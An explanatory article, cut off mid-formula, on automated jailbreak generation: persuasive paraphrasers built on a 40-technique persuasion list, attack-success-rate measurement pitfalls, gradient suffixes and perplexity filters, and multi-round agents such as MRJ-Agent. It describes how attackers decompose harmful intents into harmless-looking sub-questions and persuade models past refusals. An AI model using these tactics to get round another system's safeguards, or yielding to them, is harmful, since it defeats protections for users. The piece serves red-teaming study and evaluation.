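# Persuasion-based and fixed-strategy jailbreak generation, and why predefined strategies limit the range of attacks

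## What is a jailbreak generator, and what makes its strategies fixed?

A jailbreak generator is a program, usually a language model itself, that writes inputs meant to make another language model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Developers and academic researchers use these generators to test chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many generators work from a fixed list of strategies that people wrote in advance, such as citing an authority, appealing to sympathy, or starting with an innocent question and escalating. It is still unclear how much a fixed list limits the range of weaknesses a test can find.

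A language model first learns to continue text of every kind, including harmful text. Its developers then train it further to behave as an assistant, which includes teaching it to refuse harmful requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers do this by pairing harmful queries with refusals and fine-tuning the model on the pairs, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which refusals made up only about 5% of the training examples, and the model then responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. The training also makes models refuse some harmless requests, because they learn to react to innocent phrases that happened to appear in the harmful queries.

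Refusal therefore depends heavily on how a request is phrased. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, shows the company's o3 model refusing a technical question in one phrasing and fully answering it in another that gave no hint of a harmful purpose. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a method that scores the answer instead of sorting requests into allowed and forbidden. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a severely unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. An attacker who gets past the refusal then gains little unless the answer itself is harmful.

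A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that does get such an answer. Looking for jailbreaks is one form of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. People first did this by hand, and still do. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *HarmBench* that manual red teaming scales poorly and cannot cover the rare and odd situations a widely used model will encounter. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives a second reason to automate, which is that developers want successful attacks as training material, in a volume and variety that people cannot supply. In OpenAI's own comparison, its attacker model, also called GPT‑Red, succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. Those attacks were prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page that the target reads. The argument about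 scale also applies to jailbreaks, but the figures do not carry over directly.

### The attack loop

An automated attack starts from an intent, which is the attack's harmful goal. An attacker model turns the intent into a prompt, and a target model answers the prompt. A judge, which may be a person, a word-matching rule or another language model, decides whether the answer counts as a success. In the notation of *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the attacker samples a prompt y given an intent x, the target samples a response z given y, and the judge rates the harm in z.

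As a harmless example, suppose developers trained a library chatbot never to give away the ending of a novel. The intent is to learn the ending. The attacker model writes a question, the chatbot replies, and the judge checks whether the reply contains the ending. If the chatbot gives a friendly reply about the novel's themes, it hasn't refused, but the attack has still failed. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, has the judge compare the answer with the original request and ignore the rewritten prompt, because rewriting can change a request beyond recognition. For example, the attacker model might drift into asking about a different novel and get a full answer, but the attack would still have failed.

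Some attackers send only one prompt. Others read the target's answer and try again, either in a new conversation or, for multi-round agents, in the next turn of the same one. An attack policy is the rule an attacker uses to choose its next prompt, given the intent and the conversation so far. A programmer can write this rule by hand, or the attacker can learn it in training.

### Attack success rate

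Researchers usually summarize a test with an attack success rate (ASR), the share of intents for which the attacker succeeds at least once within a stated maximum number of attempts. Suppose an attacker makes three attempts at each of four intents, with these results.

| Intent | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fails | succeeds | fails |
| B | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
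| C | fails | fails | fails |
| D | fails | fails | succeeds |

With a budget of one attempt, the ASR is 25%, because only B succeeds. With a budget of three, it is 75%, though the attacker has not improved. Mazeika and colleagues define ASR by counting prompts instead of intents, which gives 4 out of 12, or 33%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual ASR is a share of goals, despite its name, so a researcher can raise it just by making it easier to succeed at each goal.

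If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that when p is 1%, this chance is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published comparison had allowed one method 392 responses per request and the other only one. The formula does not apply to attackers that learn from their failures, because their attempts are not independent.

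Repeating a request unchanged can therefore work nearly as well as a clever jailbreak method. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and sampled 50 answers to each at a setting that makes the output very random. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful to begin with, but it is still a reason to distrust a high ASR reported without a repetition baseline.

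An attack's measured success rate depends as much on the judge as on the budget. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It scored 96.0% when the judge only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. On one target, 31 of 50 answers had only translated the request back into English. The same team reversed the ranking of two other attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. Iterative rewriting scored 64% and a fictional-scenario method 32% under the first set of rules, but they scored 16% and 66% under the second.

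Most of the intents in this literature come from two test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. AdvBench, introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), contains about 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce. HarmBench (Mazeika and colleagues) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that more than 45% of AdvBench's entries have a near-duplicate elsewhere in the set, so an ASR on AdvBench counts some intents several times. It also found that both sets rely on overt trigger words that real attackers would avoid.

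### How attackers and targets learn

Developers train attacker models with the same methods used to train the target models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives an input with a finished answer, and training adjusts its parameters to make each token (word or word fragment) of that answer more probable. The model learns to imitate the example answers, so the same method can teach it to refuse or to write jailbreaks like those in the examples.

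Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same input, raising the probability of the answer marked as better relative to the worse one. For an attacker model, the better answer might be a prompt that succeeded and the worse one a prompt that the target refused. The attacker model therefore learns from failures as well as successes, though usually from a stored collection of them.

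In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a scoring rule or another model rates them, and training makes highly rated attempts more probable. Guo and colleagues reward their attacker when the judge reports a success and penalise it for diverging too far from its starting model. An attacker with no prior knowledge of jailbreaks succeeds so rarely that it has almost nothing to learn from, so they first fine-tuned theirs on 2,000 examples. Defenders commonly combine the two methods as well. *RISA* (2026) describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT combined fine-tuning on demonstrations with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a separate model trained on ranked answers.

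### Readable prompts and unreadable suffixes

These attackers write prompts in ordinary sentences, but another family of attacks produces strings that no person would write. Zou and colleagues appended 20 tokens to an unchanged harmful request. At each step, their program used the gradients of an open model (numbers that indicate how a small change in the input would alter the output) to find token swaps likely to make the answer begin with agreement, then tested a batch of swaps and kept the best. After 500 steps the suffix typically reads as gibberish, but it can work on models that were not used to create it. When the team tried several suffixes on each of 388 harmful behaviours, GPT-3.5 complied with 86.6% of them.

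Gibberish is easy to detect by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a filter that blocked any prompt whose perplexity exceeded that of every request in AdvBench. The filter caught nearly all the gradient-search suffixes, but it also blocked roughly one ordinary prompt in ten, which is too many for a filter that discards what it catches.

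The same defence does almost nothing against readable attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that a perplexity filter, tried at five thresholds, flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent attacks, 346 of them successful. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) removed the 20% of all prompts with the highest perplexity, which left 213 prompts from gradient search and 1,038 from each of two attacks that write readable text.

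Readable attacks also matter because people without technical expertise can write them. Gradient search requires programming skill, computing power and access to at least one model's internals. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that research had concentrated on attacks by security experts and overlooked the millions of ordinary users who might persuade a model to break its rules, deliberately or not. Their persuasive adversarial prompts are requests rewritten with persuasion techniques that people use on one another.

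### Strategy, wording and the meanings of "fixed"

A strategy is a nameable way of asking, and the same strategy can be worded in any number of ways. Zeng and colleagues illustrate their techniques with the harmless request that somebody quit smoking. A speaker using the logical appeal, which relies on reasoning, might say, "Smoking damages the lungs, and stopping lets them recover, so it makes sense to stop," or "Add up what you spend on cigarettes in a year and ask what else it would buy." These two sentences share few words but use the same strategy. "Most of your friends have given up, and they're glad they did" makes the same request by social proof, an appeal to what others do. A generator could produce a thousand versions of the first two sentences without ever using social proof, so measures of diversity that only compare words can mislead.

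Researchers who call an attacker's strategies fixed may mean its list of strategies, its stored training examples or its plan for a conversation. The list, or strategy library, is fixed if someone wrote it in advance and it does not grow. Zeng and colleagues drew their list of 40 techniques, in 13 groups, from social science. Their attacker receives a request and the name of one technique, then rewrites the request using that technique. It can vary the wording, but it does not add techniques to the list in response to successes or failures.

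Stored examples can limit an attacker even when it has no list of strategies. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) fine-tunes Mistral-7B, a small open model, as an attacker on 529 pairs of a harmful request and a reframing of it that had worked. People wrote the first versions of the reframings, then refined and checked them against the target. The model is given no list of strategies, but those pairs are all it has to imitate. Other teams have a language model write the examples, producing a synthetic corpus. Whoever wrote the examples, training on a stored set without new attempts against a target is called offline training.

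A conversation plan constrains a generator differently from a fixed set of strategies. A multi-round agent may have instructions to move from general questions to specific ones over, say, five turns, whatever the target replies. Another agent with the same strategies could change course after a refusal. The two agents differ in their attack policies, so counting the strategies in their libraries would not reveal the difference.

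An attacker can be fixed in one of these respects and free in another. Guo and colleagues first trained their attacker to imitate 2,000 examples taken from existing jailbreak strategies, then used reinforcement learning to train it on new attempts. They instruct it to invent a strategy and give it no list to choose from. Conversely, a team could retrain a persuasive paraphraser every week on its latest successes and still limit it to 40 techniques.

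Guo and colleagues, who propose an alternative, attribute the limited diversity and effectiveness of earlier attackers to predefined strategies. Xu and colleagues similarly conclude from a survey of published attacks that most still rely on strategies devised by people, and that the resulting prompts often repeat the same patterns. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated red teamers often either repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that do not work. If that is right, removing predefined strategies helps a tester only if the new strategies also work.

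## How does a persuasive paraphraser work?

A persuasive paraphraser is a language model that rewrites a plain request using a named persuasion technique. Zeng and colleagues built the paraphraser that later studies copy or compare against. They argued that earlier attacks treated a chat model as either an algorithm to exploit or a follower of instructions. They wanted to know whether a model trained on human language can also be persuaded by the appeals that work on people.

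### The list of techniques

Zeng and colleagues took their 40 techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. Each technique has a name, a definition and an example that uses it to ask someone to quit smoking. Logical appeal, for instance, uses reasoning but "not necessarily with lots of information", which separates it from evidence-based persuasion. In its example, the speaker names diseases that smoking makes more likely, says that each cigarette shortens life by 11 minutes and that quitting undoes some of the damage, and asks the smoker to make a logical choice.

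The full list below uses the 15 headings in the paper's table, although the paper counts 13 groups. Zeng and colleagues class the techniques under the last three headings as unethical because they leave the listener worse off.

| Group | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Information | evidence-based persuasion, logical appeal |
| Credibility | expert endorsement, non-expert testimonial, authority endorsement |
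| Norms | social proof, injunctive norm |
| Commitment | foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face, public commitment |
| Relationship | alliance building, complimenting, shared values, relationship leverage, loyalty appeals |
| Exchange | favor, negotiation |
| Appraisal | encouragement, affirmation |
| Emotion | positive emotional appeal, negative emotional appeal, storytelling |
| Information bias | anchoring, priming, framing, confirmation bias |
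| Linguistics | reciprocity, compensation |
| Scarcity | supply scarcity, time pressure |
| Reflection | reflective thinking |
| Threat | threats |
| Deception | false promises, misrepresentation, false information |
| Social sabotage | rumors, social punishment, creating dependency, exploiting weakness, discouragement |

A single prompt cannot fully carry out all of these techniques. Foot-in-the-door means making a small request to prepare for a larger one, which takes at least two messages. Reciprocity, as defined in this list, means adapting to the other party's way of speaking, but the other party has not yet spoken when the first prompt is sent. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge both problems and also note that people mix techniques within a message, whereas their paraphraser receives one technique name at a time.

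### Training the paraphraser

Zeng and colleagues trained a model to paraphrase requests because they needed tens of thousands of rewrites that kept the original intent, and GPT-4 couldn't produce these reliably. When they gave GPT-4 the definition of a technique and asked it to rewrite a request, its safety training sometimes led it to change the request instead of rephrasing it. For example, it turned a request about self-harm into a question about coping with painful feelings. They add that a tester who has a model without such safeguards may not need to train one.

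To create training examples, the researchers found one prompt that reliably got GPT-4 to rewrite a particular harmful request. GPT-4 wrote three persuasive versions of that request for each of the 40 techniques, making 120 examples. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on these examples through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, using the default settings. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, which was an advantage here.

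Each example consists of a request x, a technique name s and a finished rewrite y. Supervised fine-tuning minimises

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, s, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the t-th token of the rewrite. The target model's answer does not appear anywhere in this formula. The paraphraser learns what an appeal to authority looks like, but it gets no information about whether the appeal works.

Although all 120 examples concerned the same request, the paraphraser could also rewrite other requests. Three annotators checked 240 of its prompts, six for each technique, and found that 223 (92.9%) applied the technique correctly. Of the 240, 10% had the target play a character and about 8% set up an imaginary world, so there was little overlap with existing role-playing jailbreaks.

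For a later experiment, the team trained another paraphraser on 230 prompts that had succeeded against GPT-3.5. Success influenced the choice of training examples, but the objective was still imitation. The team balanced the prompts across techniques and kinds of harm, with about six per technique, so the paraphraser could not learn from the sample which techniques worked best. It did not need to, because the experimenters supplied the technique names and worked through the whole list. In the terms introduced earlier, the strategy library is fixed, the training is offline, and the attack policy is a loop over the 40 technique names.

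### The broad scan

The team first tested the paraphraser on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They divided OpenAI's usage policies into 14 risk categories with three subcategories each, and had GPT-4 write one harmful request per subcategory, 42 in all. The paraphraser then wrote 20 variants of each request with each of 40 techniques, producing 33,600 prompts. GPT-4 also rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

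GPT-3.5 refused all 42 requests in their plain form, but it gave some harmful answers in every category when the requests were rephrased persuasively. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the most effective techniques, and in certain categories more than 60% of their prompts succeeded. Threats worked poorly. Persuasion worked best for requests about fraud and other illegal activity, and less well for requests for hateful or violent content. Zeng and colleagues suggest that hateful content was harder to get because developers have clearer guidelines for recognising it.

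The most effective technique depended on the type of harm. Logical appeal worked very well on requests for unauthorised legal advice but less well on political campaigning, while negative emotional appeal showed the opposite pattern. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot solve the problem by blocking a few techniques. The pattern also suggests that testers who shorten their list of techniques will miss weaknesses that a longer list would find. However, the evidence for any particular pairing of technique and harm is limited, because the 60 prompts for each pairing are variants of only three requests. One unusual request could therefore shift a third of the result.

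### The iterative probe, and what a "trial" contains

The figure that made the method well known comes from another experiment, which used the paraphraser trained on successful prompts. The team took 50 requests from AdvBench, with near-duplicates removed. For each one, the paraphraser rewrote the request with one technique, the target answered, and the judge scored the answer. If the score was below 5, the team tried the next technique in a new conversation. They called a pass through all 40 techniques a trial, and they allowed up to ten trials.

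Within ten trials, the paraphraser succeeded on 92% of the requests against Llama 2 7B, 94% against GPT-3.5 and 92% against GPT-4. Ten trials allow up to 400 prompts per request. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of 0.63% would be enough to reach 92% after 400 prompts. The real chances were surely uneven, and the broad scan suggests that some were far higher. Still, we can't tell from the 92% alone whether the paraphraser usually succeeds on the first prompt or only once in 150.

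A long search also gives the judge more chances to count a failure as a success. If the judge wrongly gives an answer a 5, the search stops and the request counts as a success, but if it wrongly gives a 4, the search continues with the next technique. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of judge agreed well with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.792 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). That level of agreement is good for a single answer but leaves room for error over hundreds.

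The number of attempts doesn't fully explain persuasion's success. Zeng and colleagues compared persuasion at three trials, or up to 120 prompts, with PAIR, an earlier method in which an attacker model revises its prompt after reading the target's answer. With a similar number of prompts allowed for each, persuasion succeeded on 88% of the requests against GPT-4 and PAIR on 54%. Unreadable suffixes, which the team built by gradient search on open models and then tried on GPT-4, succeeded on none. The data hardly support the team's suggestion that more capable models may be easier to persuade. They based it on GPT-4 being more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 in the early trials, but at three trials persuasion succeeded on 44 requests against GPT-4 and 43 against GPT-3.5, and by ten trials the difference had reversed.

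The attack never succeeded against two Claude models from 2023, Claude Instant 1 and Claude 2. Over three trials, the team sent each model 6,000 prompts, 120 for each of 50 requests, and the judge gave no response a 5. The team speculates that Anthropic's use of feedback from an AI model in training might be the reason, but did not test this.

Claude 2 was still vulnerable to other jailbreaks, though. In an appendix on defences, Zeng and colleagues combined the same 50 requests with 77 handwritten jailbreak templates, most of which set up an imaginary scene. Of the resulting 3,850 prompts, 376 succeeded against Claude 2 and 16 against Claude Instant 1. A tester using only the persuasive paraphraser would have found nothing wrong with Claude 2, because the paraphraser's list did not include the strategy that worked. This is direct evidence that testing with a predefined list can miss a weakness,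 although the strategy that exposed this one was also already known.

### How 40 techniques became five

Zeng and colleagues published their list but withheld the trained paraphraser to keep people from using it to rewrite harmful requests in bulk. Other researchers who want to include persuasion in a comparison therefore have to build a substitute. The HarmBench team set the pattern by prompting a general-purpose model to do the rewriting and keeping only the five techniques that looked strongest in the broad scan. They used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, to save money. Results tables often label this version PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts), the same abbreviation as the original.

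*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) also used five techniques, with GPT-4 and Mixtral as writers. *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (Ke, Lai and colleagues, 2025) trained its own paraphraser, but on only five techniques. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) used only logical appeal for its PAP baseline, citing it as the technique with the highest success rate in the original paper. The table shows that some of these results have little in common.

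| Test | Techniques | Writer | Prompts per request | Share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 40 | trained GPT-3.5 | up to 400 | requests | 92% on GPT-4 |
| HarmBench | 5 | prompted Mixtral | 5 | prompts | 16.8% on GPT-4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | prompted GPT-4 and Mixtral | varied | prompts | 69.9%, mean of ten models |
| Ke and colleagues | 5 | trained GPT-3.5 | 1 in each of four rounds | requests | 90% on GPT-4, fourth round |

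The 92% and the 16.8% both concern the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and they do not contradict each other because they measure different things. The 92% is the chance of at least one success in a search of up to 400 prompts, while the 16.8% is the average success rate of single prompts from a different writer, with a different judge and different requests. Either number is misleading about how well persuasion works if it is given without these conditions. The ranking of methods changes too. In HarmBench, PAIR succeeded on 39.3% of requests against this GPT-4, far more than persuasion did. PAIR could still revise its prompts after seeing the target's answers, while persuasion no longer had its long search.

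On GPT-3.5, HarmBench's persuasive prompts succeeded 15.4% of the time, compared with 21.3% for the unaltered requests. This may be because a rewrite can soften a request so much that even a full answer no longer contains what the original asked for. A new attack that beats "PAP" in a table based on the five-technique version has beaten five prompts from a general-purpose model, but it isn't necessarily better than the method Zeng and colleagues described.

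The five-technique version did better in a study by Zhang and colleagues than in HarmBench's own tests. They tried it on 200 HarmBench requests, and on average 69.9% of the prompts succeeded against ten models that were not used to prepare them. The three other single-prompt attacks they tested scored between 48.6% and 52.4%. Their paraphrasers, targets and judge all differed from HarmBench's, so we can't tell which of these explains the better result.

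Zhang and colleagues also report that at least one prompt succeeded for 76.2% of requests. The test included at least one prompt for 98.5% of requests, so this share could have been much higher. If each prompt had succeeded independently with a probability of 69.9%, even two prompts for each of these requests would have raised the share to about 90%. Differences between the target models and an uneven number of prompts per request may explain part of the gap. But the gap also suggests that the five techniques tend to succeed on the same requests, in which case a tester gains less from having all five than if they succeeded on different ones.

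Ke and colleagues' comparison with earlier work illustrates the risk of copying a baseline from another paper. They rewrote 520 harmful requests with their five techniques, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the results, and used it to attack five models in four rounds. After each round, they gave the attacker a weighted average of its success rates on the five targets and asked it to do better. Its success rate against GPT-4 rose from 64% in the first round to 90% in the fourth. They compare this with the 88% that Zeng and colleagues reported for three trials, and conclude that their technique generally outperforms the original.

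On 50 requests, the difference between 90% and 88% is one request. The standards for success also differed. Zeng and colleagues required the highest score from a judge that read the answer, whereas Ke and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Ke and colleagues stopped at the fourth round because later prompts drifted from the original intent and drew irrelevant answers, which a check for refusal phrases counts as successes. Their training set has 520 requests, the same number as AdvBench, and their 50 test requests come from AdvBench, so the attacker had probably seen the test requests in training.

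### Later studies with single prompts

Researchers have continued to shorten or regroup the list. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, reduces the 40 techniques to six categories. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) instead uses psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of influence, and has an uncensored model rewrite each request once per principle. Zeng and colleagues had foreseen that using a model without safeguards would make training unnecessary.

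Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent figures in *IndicSafeEval*. They chose six techniques from the original list, gave GPT-5.1 definitions and a few examples, and had it rewrite 300 harmful requests with each technique. The safety training of this much newer model evidently did not stop it from writing all 1,800 prompts. They then translated the prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi with Google Translate, and sent each translation once to each of five open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters.

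In English, 66.2% of the prompts succeeded. This rate counts each prompt separately and doesn't depend on a long search. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, counted scores of both 4 and 5 as successes. In a check of 400 answers, it counted 73% as successes, while human annotators counted 67%. Some requests were for political lobbying or personal financial advice, where an answer that breaks a developer's policy may do little harm.

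For three of the models, Mondal and colleagues compared responses to persuasive and plain prompts to measure the effect of persuasion. In the four Indian languages, persuasion raised the success rate by an average of 39.1 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 31.6 for Gemma3-4B, but by only 11.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, which already answered many of the plain requests.

Their results also cast doubt on picking the strongest techniques once and reusing them. In English, misrepresentation came first of the six, with 73.8%, and authority endorsement came fifth, with 64.6%. In Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, authority endorsement came first. Only confirmation bias had the same rank in every language, coming last each time. The usual top five come from a scan of one English-language target from 2023, and there is little reason to expect the same order for other models or languages.

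### Results on newer models

Most of this work used models that were small or old at the time. Mondal and colleagues also tested two larger models, but only on physical harm, one of their ten risk categories. In the four Indian languages, 46.8% of the persuasive prompts succeeded against Llama-3.3-70B and 46.1% against GPT-4o-mini. Both models were far from the strongest available in 2026.

Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, tested models that were current in May 2026: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model served as the attacker and tried, over five turns of conversation, to get a target to write an essay against a scientific or historical consensus, without a paraphraser or a list of techniques. The researchers gave the attacker the claim, asked it for a new argument every turn, and suggested a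 fictional framing if the target kept refusing, but left it to devise the rest. Another model read the conversation and counted a success if any of the five replies contained such an essay.

Across 540 conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the essay in 51% of those where it was the target, Qwen3.5 in 24% and Grok 4.20 in 11%. The results varied greatly by topic. Opus always wrote the essay when the topic was creationism, but no model wrote more than one essay denying the Holocaust. Some attacks failed because Qwen3.5, as the attacker, at times declined to argue for the worst claims.

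Opus was the strongest attacker, and it used arguments that nobody had suggested to it. It told one target that other AI systems routinely handled the same request, and told another that refusing even to set out an argument prevents readers from evaluating it. The first argument is social proof, which was on the list of techniques that Zeng and colleagues had published two years before. A capable model can evidently use a listed technique without being given the list, so an attacker that invents its own strategies does not necessarily find new ones.

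The 51% and the 0% for the Claude models of 2023 come from different tests, so they don't show that Claude has become easier to persuade. Nogueira and colleagues asked for one-sided essays and used an attacker that could respond to each refusal, while most AdvBench requests seek more dangerous help. None of the studies described here has run a trained paraphraser with all 40 techniques against a model from 2026, so they offer no recent figure to compare with the 92%.

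Persuasion research has been moving from single prompts to conversations. *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems* (Liu and Lin, 2025) estimates the target model's personality traits from its answers to harmless questions, then chooses a matching form of manipulation and uses it over several turns. The attack's average success rate was 88.1% on models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. However, *PsychJail* (2026) points out that most work on persuasion still studies types of prompts rather than attack policies that learn how to persuade during a conversation.

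## How is a multi-round jailbreak agent trained?

A multi-round jailbreak agent spreads its intent over several turns, so no single message reveals it. With the library chatbot from earlier, an agent might ask what kind of novel it is, then who the main characters are, and then which of them could appear in a sequel. Only the last question relates to the ending, and it looks innocent on its own.

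A filter that reads one message at a time may find nothing to block in a multi-turn jailbreak. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, argue that a defender may need to inspect the whole session, or even several linked sessions, to see the attacker's intent. They also found that an attack's success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised that intent across turns than on the length of the conversation or the number of messages.

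The attacker's task changes too. A persuasive paraphraser needs only a request and the name of a technique, whereas an agent has to react to what the target wrote. Its attack policy π produces message number t by sampling

xₜ ~ π(· | x₀, x₁, y₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁),

where x₀ is the intent, x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the agent's earlier messages and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the target's answers.

It is hard to tell which of these messages contributed to a success, because a useful early question usually gets a harmless answer. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) took successful attack dialogues, deleted one earlier exchange at a time, and had the target answer the final question again. The attack still succeeded after 52.9% of the deletions, and some of the other 47.1% may have failed by chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. An agent that imitates successful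 dialogues therefore probably learns to ask many questions it doesn't need.

### Scripts that never change

The simplest multi-round attack uses a list of questions and no trained agent. In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) built 1,500 such lists from two five-step templates based on the foot-in-the-door principle. The template for illegal activities starts with general questions about the topic and ends with a harmful question under a professional pretext. In the template for offensive views, the user feigns confusion before asking the model to defend the view. GPT-5 generated 1,000 topics for the first template and 500 for the second. The researchers had chosen these templates after trying many framings on several models, so they had already done the searching that an agent would do in training.

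Because the scripts don't change in response to the target's answers, they make it easy to isolate how much the conversation itself contributes to an attack's success. Kumarappan and Mujoo sent each final question twice, once after the other four questions and once alone. The table shows the success rates for illegal activities.

| Target | Final question alone | After the other four |
|---|---|---|
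| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% |

The earlier turns made a large difference to most of the OpenAI models and almost none to the other two. The results for offensive views are less informative because the judge's instructions counted any answer with quotation marks or bold text as a success. GPT-4o Mini scored 88.0% on offensive views even without the earlier turns.

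The dataset is also less varied than it looks, because its conversations cover different topics but each uses one of only two strategies. Kumarappan and Mujoo report that 98.4% of the conversations are unique and that their average similarity is only 0.036. But their similarity measure gives little weight to words that occur in every text, so the templates' wording hardly affects the score.

### How MRJ-Agent's training dialogues are made

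In *MRJ-Agent*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) set out to replace scripts of this kind. They criticised earlier multi-round attacks as rigid and ineffective because those attacks relied on instructions written by people. Instead, they produced example dialogues and trained an agent on them.

They began by having a language model split each harmful request into sub-questions that were individually as harmless as possible. This can go wrong in two ways: a sub-question may simply repeat the request, or the series may drift into something innocent. To catch both, the team used a sentence embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is

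I(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(x′)‖).

Here x is the original request, x′ is the text compared with it, and φ(x) and φ(x′) are their vectors. The numerator is the dot product of the vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, which suggests unrelated texts.

The first sub-question had to have a similarity to the original request below 0.25, so that it did not repeat the request, and later ones had to become gradually more similar. A language model also merged each series back into one question, and the team discarded the series if the merged question's similarity to the original was below 0.85. The series that passed had an average of 6.37 sub-questions and an average similarity of 0.87.

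Cosine similarity is better at detecting a change of topic than a change of purpose. In the paper's example about online exams, a series that drifted into the ethics of exam conduct ended with a question scoring 0.75, while the series the team accepted ended at 0.82. "How does the novel end?" and "Why do readers hate learning how the novel ends?" would probably also score as similar, although only the first asks for the ending.

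Next, a language model rewrote the sub-questions using 13 persuasion strategies. Wang and colleagues derived these from Zeng and colleagues' list of 40 techniques by dropping those they considered ineffective and grouping many of the rest. "Multi-faceted evidence", for instance, combines data, expert opinion and confirmation bias. The strategies also include foot-in-the-door and reciprocity, which can be fully carried out in a dialogue but not in a single prompt.

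Finally, the team sent the plain and rewritten questions to several target models, and a judge scored how harmful the answers were. No strategy was best for every kind of request, and the same questions worked on some models and failed on others. Zeng and colleagues had dealt with this by trying all 40 techniques in turn. Wang and colleagues wanted an agent that would choose a strategy based on the request and the target's answers.

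### The two objectives

Wang and colleagues trained two versions of the agent from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the questions in the highest-scoring dialogues. Training looks for the model π that maximises

E₍ₓ, y_w₎∼D [log π(y_w | x)].

D is the set of stored dialogues, and E is the average over examples drawn from it. The input x is the intent together with the conversation so far, y_w is the next question in a high-scoring dialogue (w stands for "winner"), and π(y_w | x) is the probability that the model writes that question. The paper uses x and y loosely, but this reading fits its statement that the model learns a style of questioning. The objective is the same as the paraphraser's, except that the input includes the conversation and the objective is written as something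 to maximise instead of a loss to minimise.

The result of this stage is a model called π_basic. The second stage starts from a copy, π_red, and trains it by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard form of preference optimisation. It minimises

−E₍ₓ, y_w, y_l₎∼D [log σ(f_w − f_l)],

with

f_w = log [π_red(y_w | x) / π_basic(y_w | x)] and f_l = log [π_red(y_l | x) / π_basic(y_l | x)].

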